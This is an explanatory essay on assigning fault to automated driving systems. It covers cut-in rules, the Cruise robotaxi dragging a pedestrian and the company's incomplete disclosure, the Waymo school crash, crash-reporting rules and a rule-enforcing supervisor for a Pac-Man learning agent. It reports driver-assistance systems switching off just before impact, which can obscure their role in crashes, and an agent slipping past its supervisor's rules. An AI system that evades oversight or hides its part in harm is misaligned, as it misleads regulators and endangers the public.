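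All of these models brake harder than real people usually do. In the cut-ins that Liu and colleagues analysed, only one driver in a hundred braked harder than 4.41 m/s², well below the models' 6 m/s². The models may still be realistic, because most cut-ins do not require such hard braking. But everyday driving data cannot show whether a competent driver would brake that hard in an emergency. Recordings of crashes and near-crashes would be a better test.

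### How closely people cut in

These violations are common. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers, using recordings made by the Waymo cars. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 m in front of the human drivers. When the car being cut in on was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

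With both cars travelling at 50 km/h, RSS would require a distance of 18.4 m using Hasuo's values. A typical cut-in therefore leaves an automated car with less than half its safe distance, even though it did nothing to reduce the gap.

Of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, 9.1 per cent left less than 5 m, compared with 14.4 per cent in front of human drivers. If drivers were simply taking advantage of a car they expect to give way, one would expect more of these close cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, not fewer. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some people may have learned, correctly, that the car brakes reliably. They add that automated cars leave larger gaps, which give people more space to move into, and that the recordings cannot be used to separate this effect from what drivers intend.

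They recommend that automated cars add at least 2 m to their safety margin when another car is alongside. The extra room would help with any single cut-in, but it might also encourage more cut-ins.

Liu and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, through 36 simulated cut-ins three times each, at about 30 km/h. It had no collisions in the 108 runs, although 82 started with a gap of less than 2 m. It began braking at the instant the other car moved sideways in 98 runs, and within 0.1 s in the other 10.

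It was less good at judging how hard to brake. Its average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, whether the situation required 0.11 m/s² or 4.88 m/s². Liu and colleagues rated its response as overcautious in most runs. It took 13.9 to 15.3 s to return to 90 per cent of its earlier speed, which is towards the slow end of the range for human drivers.

Autoware reacted quickly partly because the simulator gave it the exact positions of the other cars. On a real road, it would first have to detect their movement. The speeds were also far below those on a motorway.

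### Blameless but still in a crash

Critics of blame rules object that a car can follow all of them and still fail to prevent a crash it could have foreseen. In the 11 m case under the UN test, if the system had been travelling 1 m/s slower when the other car crossed the line, with the same gap, it would have needed 9.9 m and avoided the collision. Perhaps the other driver had been indicating for several seconds while catching up with a slow lorry, and a careful person would have slowed down. But the test covers only what happens once the other car crosses the lane line, so it leaves out the earlier choice of whether to slow down. The Colorado judges similarly feared that a jury might look only at what a driver did on the ice.

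Simulations provide some evidence of this. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searched for failures and found a collision between a car and a pedestrian in which the behaviour it checked counted as proper under RSS at every time step. But it used only some of the RSS rules, so the result does not show that the full set would have allowed the crash.

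Autoware is a clearer example, though it was not using RSS. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout where it had priority, and reacted only once they were in its path. It crashed in 46 per cent of the runs that tested this. Having the right of way was a good defence against blame, but did not prevent the crashes.

Supporters of RSS can reply that its rules forbid this. One of its five principles is that "right of way is given, not taken", and another requires drivers to avoid a crash if they can do so without causing a different one. They can also say that no rules can require drivers to guard against every possible danger. A driver in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars on both sides from swerving into them, and could rule out such a crash only by not driving. A driver who slowed down for every possible cut-in would hold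 up traffic and perhaps get cut in on more often.

This is a good reply when the cut-in is a surprise, but it is less convincing when there are clear signs that it is coming. The RSS duty to evade begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. RSS also predicts the other car's path from its current movement, so an indicator that has been flashing for five seconds makes no difference. Hasuo suggests that future versions of RSS should account for drivers' intentions and knowledge, including turn signals. A follower who saw the signal and had room to slow down would then have a duty to do so before the other car reached the line.

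## Robotaxi collisions with people who suddenly enter the road

A pedestrian can appear from behind a parked van with no warning, whereas a car about to cut in usually drifts towards the lane line first and often signals. In one second, a car doing 18 mph travels eight metres. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have hit people who entered the road suddenly. Their sensors recorded what happened in unusual detail, so investigators can work out when each car could still have stopped. They have found it harder to agree on how quickly a competent driver would have reacted, or how fast such a driver would have been going.

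### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 pm, an empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in the centre of San Francisco. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and its driver fled. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped with her underneath, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

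Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines, counting from the moment the robotaxi touched the woman:

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
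|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Between 13.5 and 17.6 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
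| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 mph |

### The impact

Exponent concluded that reasonable human drivers would probably have hit the woman too. According to its summary, the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman cites a more damaging finding from Exponent's analysis, that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had started braking as she entered its lane.

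The timeline supports that passage. The robotaxi had 6.6 m to stop from 18.4 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, takes 4.8 m, which leaves about 0.2 s to react. A computer might react that fast, though no person could. The robotaxi's software took about half a second to send the braking command, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

Koopman also looks for prior fault. California's traffic code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe. The robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, and many human drivers also speed up in this situation, so the acceleration is fairly weak evidence of fault.

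The robotaxi's failure to slow down after this is harder to excuse. For almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the woman was standing in a traffic lane with a car coming towards her. The paths the robotaxi predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software was not designed to account for one. Slowing down did not require predicting where she would land, though Cruise staff may have been right to call it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the robotaxi to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman points out that she might also have seen the Nissan and run back into the robotaxi's lane.

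The contributing factors Exponent listed included the car's failure to anticipate that the injured woman might re-enter its lane. The police report cited both her and the Nissan's driver for traffic offences, and called the driver "most at fault".

### The pull-over

The pull-over is much easier to judge. According to Exponent, the woman was so close to the robotaxi at impact that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software had lost track of her and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

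That mistake determined what the car did next. After a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was programmed to move to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Its left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped again only because its wheels were not turning as they should. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

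Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another one. But this car had just hit something its software could not identify, and it did not need to move immediately. Koopman argues that it should have needed permission to move from Cruise's remote operators, who connected to the car only after it had started moving. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

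The woman's sudden arrival in the road may excuse the impact, but it does not excuse dragging her afterward. Once the car had stopped, the duty to restore compliance required it not to make things worse. Exponent found no broken hardware or software, so the car was doing what Cruise had designed it to do with the information it had, and Cruise is responsible for that design.

### What Cruise told the authorities

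At 3.45 am an engineering director posted news of the dragging on Cruise's internal chat. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company met officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman.

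Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone meant to deceive them. In Cruise's favour, the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging. But the lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors, and interviewed none of the officials. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that their report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

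Cruise had hours to prepare its disclosure, knew the facts and could have described them in one sentence. Its failure to do so was also what the authorities punished. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging. In December the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments.

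In 2024, the commission fined Cruise $112,500. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, fined it $1.5 million because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. That year Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

The pull-over instead led Cruise to recall the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023 because, according to NHTSA, they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still. None of the fines was for the impact itself. Beyond the fines, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

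### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 am, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger and was driving north past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and hurried across the road in front of that car. A Chevrolet Suburban, the next car in the queue, stood between her and the approaching robotaxi. She had crossed most of the robotaxi's path when the right side of its front struck her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

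This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates causes and recommends changes. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the robotaxi's speed at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

Waymo said the car braked hard and had slowed to 6 mph when it hit her. According to TechSpot, the company also said that, based on a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

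NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a federal defect investigation five days after the crash. The regulator is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. It will also examine how closely Waymo's cars keep to speed limits around schools and what this car did after the impact.

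NHTSA described the vehicle that hid the girl as a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, said it was in a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB released this preliminary account in March 2026, when every aspect of the crash was still under investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

### How to build an attentive driver

Waymo's figure of 14 mph comes from a model of a reference driver, like those in UN Regulation No. 157. The developers of such a model must specify the driver's speed, when the danger becomes apparent, how long the driver takes to respond, and how hard the driver brakes.

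Braking is the easiest part to measure. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes one braking model whose constants came from 450 trials with 30 drivers.

Waymo's driver model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), increases its braking at a constant rate up to a maximum. The modeled driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is a more demanding standard than the average motorist.

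Timing the response is harder because real traffic rarely offers a clear starting point, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. In a laboratory, a researcher can switch on a lamp and measure how long someone takes to brake. For real traffic, the paper proposes starting the clock when events begin to depart from what the driver expected in a way that calls for a response. The evidence then builds up until the driver acts, slowly if a pedestrian strolls towards the kerb, but almost at once if a child runs out from behind an SUV.

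Waymo's researchers call the length of this build-up the ramp-up time. They fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Suppose, for illustration, that the intercept is 0.5 s and the slope is 0.5. A ramp-up of 0.2 s then gives a response time of 0.6 s, and a ramp-up of 2 s gives 1.5 s. Lowering the intercept to 0.3 s makes every response 0.2 s faster, much like choosing a quicker group of drivers. A car at 17 mph travels about 1.5 m in that time.

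*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares Waymo's software with the model driver on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. Waymo itself sets how strict the test is by choosing the model driver's response time. In the scenarios, somebody else creates the danger and the car has to respond, so they are a poor test of whether the car should have been going more slowly beforehand.

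*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a newer study of how drivers respond, has four co-authors who worked for Waymo, and the company also paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. Waymo's involvement is a reason for regulators to check the models' values, but not to dismiss the models, since few others have such good data.

### How far the verdict moves

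In San Francisco, the verdict on a human driver depends mostly on when the clock starts. The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how long a driver in the robotaxi's place could have waited before braking at 7 m/s² and still have stopped in time:

| Clock starts when | Distance left | Time available to react |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits the woman | 23 m | 2.4 s |
| She separates from the Nissan | 9.7 m | 0.6 s |
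| She enters the robotaxi's lane | 6.6 m | 0.2 s |

Exponent cites research in which most drivers responded within 1.5 s to an obvious hazard directly ahead. A driver that quick would have stopped in time if the response time is counted from the Nissan's impact, but not if it is counted from either of the later moments. Exponent thought that even counting from the impact, a driver would probably have had too little time, and mentioned glare, the windscreen pillar and the difficulty of expecting such an event, all of which could slow a driver down. These factors would have to add almost a second to the 1.5 s to prevent the driver from stopping in time, which is possible at night with the danger in another lane. But a surprise-based model might well count from the Nissan's impact, since seeing a car hit someone a few feet away is very surprising.

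In the Santa Monica collision, a small difference in reaction time would have changed the impact speed considerably. Braking at 7 m/s², a car takes 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 s, so Waymo's claim implies that its car reacted 0.3 s sooner than an attentive person would have. A person 0.2 s slower than the model would have hit the girl before braking.

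Approach speed matters at least as much. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by an amount that depends only on the braking rate and distance. Between 17 and 6 mph, it falls by 17² − 6² = 253. A car doing 15 mph needs a fall of only 15² = 225 to stop, so it would have stopped short of the girl by braking in the same place and just as hard. The same method gives the impact speed for other approaches:

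| Approach speed | Braking where the robotaxi did | Braking where the model driver would |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11.5 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 17.5 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |

The table assumes that Waymo's model driver was also driving at 17 mph. It keeps the braking points fixed, which makes the faster drivers look better than they should, because they would travel farther while reacting. A car at a different speed would also have reached the spot at a different time, perhaps after the girl had crossed.

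Waymo's comparison is reasonably sound. Even a human driver approaching at 15 mph would have hit the child harder than the robotaxi did. But the robotaxi could probably have avoided her by continuing at the speed limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. It was driving lawfully, but a child behind a queue of cars outside a school is foreseeable. If NHTSA decides that appropriate caution there meant driving at 15 mph, the robotaxi's quick reaction will not be a complete defence.

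### Crash reports without fault

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which apply regardless of who was at fault. A company must report within five days if an automated car is in a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow or involves a pedestrian or cyclist being struck. Most other crashes with over $1,000 of damage go into a monthly report.

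In July 2026, a Waymo car in Miami Beach had stopped for another car, which then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The bicycle slid into the front of the stationary robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report, which mentions no damage but lists a serious injury. A count of serious-injury crashes involving Waymo would include this one.

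Later that month, a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo car. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) names Waymo in its headline, though Waymo says the other car caused both collisions. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* traces the case to Waymo's federal report. In September, according to The Machine Record, a car in Atlanta rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red light, and Waymo had to report that collision too.

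Readers can look up most of these cases by number in NHTSA's data, which the agency publishes as spreadsheets to download and search. The file covering 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026 should include the Santa Monica crash. Crashes before that period are in an archive, and those from July and September 2026 belong in later updates.

Even a correctly traced report can mislead. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), a copy of Waymo's Santa Monica filing, gives the car's speed as 6 mph but omits its approach speed of 17 mph. Injury ratings can also change. When a speeding car hit a Waymo vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles freeway in 2024, police described the injuries as mild to moderate. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* explains that Waymo's report lists the severity as "Serious" because the company had received an allegation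 of injury.

### All crashes, paid claims or avoidable crashes

Three common ways of counting would treat these six crashes very differently. The last two columns are estimates from the published accounts, and assume that an insurer pays only when its own side was at fault:

| Crash | Federal report | Would the operator's insurer pay? | Could the robotaxi have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, October 2023 | 30412-6395 | Yes, at least for the dragging | Impact disputed, dragging yes |
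| Los Angeles freeway, May 2024 | 30270-7681 | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Santa Monica, January 2026 | 30270-13850 | Possibly | Probably, at 15 mph |
| Miami Beach, July 2026 | 30270-15830 | No | No |
| Los Angeles, July 2026 | 30270-16028 | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Atlanta, September 2026 | Monthly report | No | No |

Counting all crashes gives six. This count requires the least judgement, but it makes a car look worse whenever other people drive into it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. The regulator does not adjust the totals for distance, so a company with twice its rival's crashes may have driven ten times as far.

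The reporting threshold introduces a smaller bias the other way. If damage is $1,000 or less and the crash meets none of the five-day conditions, a company must report it only if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit something. The data therefore omit crashes in which another car puts a small dent in a robotaxi. The threshold took effect in June 2025, so crash totals can be lower after that date even if safety has not improved.

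Counting paid liability claims would reduce the six crashes to one or two. It excludes most crashes that other drivers caused, and insurers have a financial reason to investigate the rest. But people with minor injuries often make no claim, and a company can settle privately before an insurer is involved. Serious claims may take years to resolve, which makes recent driving look safer than it was. The method also works poorly where the law makes insurers pay regardless of fault, as French law does.

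A count of avoidable crashes comes closest to measuring how well the car drove, but it depends on the reference driver used for comparison. If the reference driver reacts slowly enough, almost no crash counts as avoidable. If the reference driver always starts at the robotaxi's speed, the count also leaves out crashes the robotaxi could have prevented by slowing down earlier. The operator usually holds the recordings needed to check both assumptions. Publishing the approach speed, the assumed response time and the moment the response time begins would let outsiders repeat the calculation.

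### Switching off just before impact

Crash counts can also be misleading when a driver-assistance system switches off just before an impact, because the human was technically in control when the car hit something. The best-known examples involve Tesla's Autopilot, which stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact in several crashes with stationary emergency vehicles.

A crash meets the federal rule's requirement that the system be in use if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. NHTSA also counts failed attempts to switch the system on during that time. A company therefore cannot keep a crash out of the data by having its software disengage just before impact.

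The 30-second window is long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about 870 m, so the data will include some crashes in which a driver switched the system off, drove normally for 25 seconds and then made an unrelated mistake. That is an acceptable trade-off for catching late handovers, provided that nobody treats every reported crash as the system's fault. Publishing the exact time of disengagement would help, because a driver who gets control back 0.8 s before impact can do almost nothing, whereas one who gets it back ten seconds before can usually stop.

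A late handover does not clear the driver either. These systems require constant supervision, so a driver who had looked away for several seconds may be at fault for that. The manufacturer may be at fault if it let drivers look away or designed a system that gave no earlier warning. In both cases, the fault came before the system switched off.

For driver assistance, a larger gap in the data comes from crashes the manufacturer never hears about. Many of these cars are privately owned and send little information to the company, so it may learn of a crash only if a customer complains and mentions that the system was on. Even expensive damage does not by itself make such a crash reportable.

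Disengagements can also hide a system's mistakes. If a test driver takes over and brakes in time, there is no crash to report, even if the software would have hit someone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo tried to count these cases by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. If its car would have slowed for a pedestrian, for instance, the simulation had to predict whether the driver behind would have braked in time. It used Waymo's own models of human reactions, so the number of simulated collisions again depended on how quickly the company assumed people respond.

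## Pac-Man eats a ghost at the moment it becomes forbidden

Researchers have studied an accident in the arcade game Pac-Man in which a program eats a ghost it was meant to leave alone, even though it breaks none of its rules about moves. Investigators of a robotaxi crash have to estimate what would have happened if the car had acted differently, but in a computer game anyone can look up the order of events in the code and replay the moment.

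### The game and the added rule

The researchers adapted teaching software from the University of California, Berkeley. Pac-Man moves through a maze one cell at a time and wins by eating all 97 food pellets. Each pellet earns 10 points, winning earns 500, and every step deducts 1. Two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander the maze at random. Touching a ghost normally deducts 500 points and ends the game. But after Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

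The added rule forbids eating ghosts, and researchers call a Pac-Man under this rule "vegan." A "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. A vegan Pac-Man forgoes up to 800 points a game, because each power pellet offers a chance to eat both ghosts. The vegan rule also goes against the program's training. Pac-Man learns its moves through reinforcement learning, and the version researchers call "hungry" has learned to chase scared ghosts.

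### A supervisor that filters moves

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced a separate program that enforces such rules without retraining the player. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested the program on eight sets of rules.

Before every move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the available actions (north, south, east, west or stop). It translates these into logical facts and adds the rules that apply to them. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5). Going north would take Pac-Man to (2,4), where the ghost could also go. One rule therefore classifies the ghost as in range to the north, and another forbids going north when a scared ghost is in range there. Because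 the supervisor has no information about which way the ghost will go, it forbids any move that could reasonably end with Pac-Man eating the ghost.

A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, works out which actions are forbidden. The supervisor removes them, and Pac-Man takes the remaining action with the highest expected score.

If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each action, it assumes that Pac-Man must take it, counts the rules that then apply, and subtracts the number of rules that this assumption overrides. It chooses the action with the highest result and uses Pac-Man's training to break ties.

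Over 1,000 games, the hungry Pac-Man ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. Its win rate barely changed, falling from 90.9 to 90.7 per cent.

### The collision, in order

Now suppose that the ghost at (2,5) is blue and not scared, that there is a power pellet at (2,4), and that Pac-Man is vegetarian. The original Berkeley code, DeNero and Klein, in *pacman.py (original)*, processes the next moments in this order:

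1. The supervisor finds no scared ghost, so it allows Pac-Man to go north.
2. Pac-Man moves to (2,4) and eats the power pellet, which makes both ghosts scared.
3. The game checks whether Pac-Man is touching a ghost. Contact means a distance of 0.7 cells or less, and the blue ghost is a whole cell away.
4. The blue ghost moves towards Pac-Man. Scared ghosts travel at half speed, so it gets only to (2,4.5).
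5. The game checks again and finds the ghost half a cell away. Since the ghost is scared, Pac-Man eats it.

Pac-Man cannot act between the first step and the last, so this is a simultaneous transition even though the computer handles the moves one after another. If the ghost had already been on the power pellet, Pac-Man would have eaten it at step 3.

The supervisor accounts for where a ghost might go but not for whether it might become edible. No rule forbade the move, but it produced the result that the vegetarian rule is meant to prevent.

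Neufeld and colleagues call this a quirk of the game, because the ghost becomes scared before the game decides who eats whom. Reversing the order would change the outcome, but how far depends on how long the pellet's effect is delayed:

| When the power pellet takes effect | Ghost already on the pellet | Ghost one cell away, moving in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first contact check, as in the original code | Pac-Man eats the ghost | Pac-Man eats the ghost |
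| Just after the first contact check | Pac-Man dies | Pac-Man eats the ghost |
| After the ghosts have moved | Pac-Man dies | Pac-Man dies |

With the longest delay, Pac-Man would never break the rule in this way but would lose the game instead. The same move from the same position is either a violation that gains 200 points or a mistake that breaks no rule and loses 500 points, depending on the delay the programmers chose for other reasons. Under a rule about results, Pac-Man's record depends on that choice, much as the outcome for the two drivers with neglected brakes depended on whether a child was in the road.

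### Trapped between two ghosts

Pac-Man can also eat a ghost because no permitted action is left. This is a forced violation, which the supervisor detects in advance.

Neufeld and colleagues proved that this can happen to the vegan Pac-Man in only two kinds of position. The proof counts the ways out of Pac-Man's cell:

- With one way out, a scared ghost beside Pac-Man blocks the exit and also makes stopping unsafe, since it may move into Pac-Man.
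- With two ways out, as in a corridor or a corner, two scared ghosts can block both. If one of them is right beside Pac-Man, stopping is unsafe too.
- With three or four ways out, two ghosts cannot block them all, so Pac-Man can always escape.

The last step assumes that each ghost blocks only one direction. In an open two-by-two patch of cells, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man could threaten two directions at once and leave no safe move at a three-way junction. The proof therefore holds for a maze of narrow corridors but not for every maze.

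In almost all the forced violations that Neufeld and colleagues recorded, Pac-Man had a ghost on either side. They saw the dead-end case only once in two thousand games.

A trapped Pac-Man can still choose which ghost to eat. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) adds a second ban on eating the blue ghost, so eating it breaks two rules instead of one. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 blue and 20 orange under the ordinary vegan rule. It ate both blue ghosts in dead ends, where there was no orange ghost to eat instead.

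These violations are unavoidable only at the last moment. Ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, and it does not need power pellets to win. Every forced violation of the vegan rule therefore follows from an earlier choice that Pac-Man could have avoided. Whether that choice was a prior fault depends on what Pac-Man would have had to give up to avoid it.

### Two explanations of the collision

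Neufeld and colleagues have explained the power-pellet collision in two ways. In 2021, they compared Pac-Man to an agent that does something unethical because it has "no way of recognizing that it is unethical". In 2022, they compared Pac-Man to an agent that commits to an action it believes is compliant, but whose circumstances then change.

Both comparisons excuse Pac-Man, but they differ on whether someone else may be to blame. If Pac-Man could not recognise the wrong, the designers may be responsible, because they decided what it could recognise. If circumstances changed after an acceptable decision, Pac-Man is more like Kilbride, who left his car with a valid warrant on the windscreen, and there may be nobody to blame.

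The 2021 explanation fits the facts better. An outside cause removed Kilbride's warrant, whereas Pac-Man's own move made the ghost edible. Only the ghost's movement was outside Pac-Man's control, and the supervisor already had a cautious way of dealing with that. If the supervisor's rules had treated a ghost near a power pellet as one that might become scared, they would have forbidden the move.

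The supervisor could not apply such a rule because Neufeld and colleagues had not given it the positions of the pellets. They left these out because none of the original rules mentioned pellets. The game had the information all along, so "no way of recognizing" was true only because of how they had built the supervisor. This resembles Chockler and Halpern's example of a doctor who is blameless given what they believed, but not given what they should have known.

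Still, it would be harsh to blame the designers for the first collision. It depended on a detail of the game's timing that ordinarily has nothing to do with eating ghosts, and it happened once in their first 100 vegetarian games. The 2022 explanation is also right that the move complied with every rule the supervisor had at the time, so a reviewer who marked it as disobedience would misplace the fault.

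### Keeping away from dangerous places

Neufeld and colleagues remedied this with a new rule. They identified four points in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, given the information it had, and forbade it to enter these danger zones while a ghost was nearby. The zones covered both the collision and the dead ends.

They tested the rule first on a lightly trained Pac-Man and later on a better one:

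| Test of the vegetarian Pac-Man | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 games, original rule | 94% | 1,413.8 | 1 |
| 100 games, with danger rule | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 games, original rule | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 games, with danger rule | 90.1% | 1,361.1 | 0 |

The first two rows are only weak evidence that the danger rule works but loses games. If the true rate was one collision in 100 games, 100 games would pass without a collision about 37 per cent of the time even without the new rule. The drop of seven percentage points in games won disappeared in the larger test.

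The danger rule did no measurable harm in the larger test, but the test could not show any benefit because the better-trained Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts under either rule. The argument for the danger rule is therefore a logical one. If the zones cover every place where the accident can happen, the rule prevents it. Neufeld and colleagues similarly say that some uses of AI may need a guarantee against even a rare bad event.

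Wider bans reduce Pac-Man's win rate much more. Neufeld and colleagues forbade the vegan Pac-Man to enter cells with power pellets, whether or not a ghost was near, so that it could never make a ghost edible. Over 1,000 games it ate no ghosts but won only 13.9 per cent of the time. When they extended the ban to three-by-four blocks of cells around the power pellets, Pac-Man won no games, because the blocks also contained ordinary food it needed to win.

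Compared with the ordinary vegan rule, the ban on power-pellet cells saved about 43 ghosts per 1,000 games but reduced wins by 768. If winning matters at all, eating a power pellet is hard to call careless, just as courts did not expect Kilbride to guard his car.

Part of this loss comes from how the supervisor works. Pac-Man had learned to play without the ban, so it kept trying to go through the forbidden cells. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best move was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could then stay there until a ghost caught it. A player trained with the ban in force might do much better.

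Training would not solve the problem if the rule took absolute priority over winning. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is avoiding collisions. Every journey carries some risk, so the car would stay in the garage.

### The same rules in another logic

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor using answer-set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as a set of rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with them. Some of the rules are weak constraints, which the solver may break for a penalty. The solver looks for the answer that breaks the fewest important ones, so it can handle positions with a permitted move and positions without one in the same way.

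Before giving its results, the paper explains that Pac-Man could still eat a ghost by meeting it at a power pellet or by getting trapped. Its vegan Pac-Man won 91.2 per cent of 1,000 games and ate 31 ghosts, compared with 90.7 per cent and 43 ghosts for the 2022 supervisor. The average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. The speed gain is clear, but chance could easily explain the difference of 12 ghosts.

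On the evidence of tests of 1,000 games each, the two vegetarian supervisors protect the blue ghost about equally well. Hatschka and colleagues' Pac-Man ate one blue ghost and won 90.6 per cent of its games, while the earlier supervisor's Pac-Man ate none in the 2022 test and won 89.3 per cent. Hatschka and colleagues instead compared their results with the earlier supervisor's test of 100 games, reporting 0.001 blue ghosts eaten per game against 0.01, and a win rate of 90.6 per cent against 94. They suggested that their Pac-Man would probably rather lose than eat a ghost, but its win rate was lower only in the comparison with the smaller test.

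They also tried a rule with an exception. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. It ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones in 1,000 games, and the extra rules did not slow the program down.

### What the violation reports leave out

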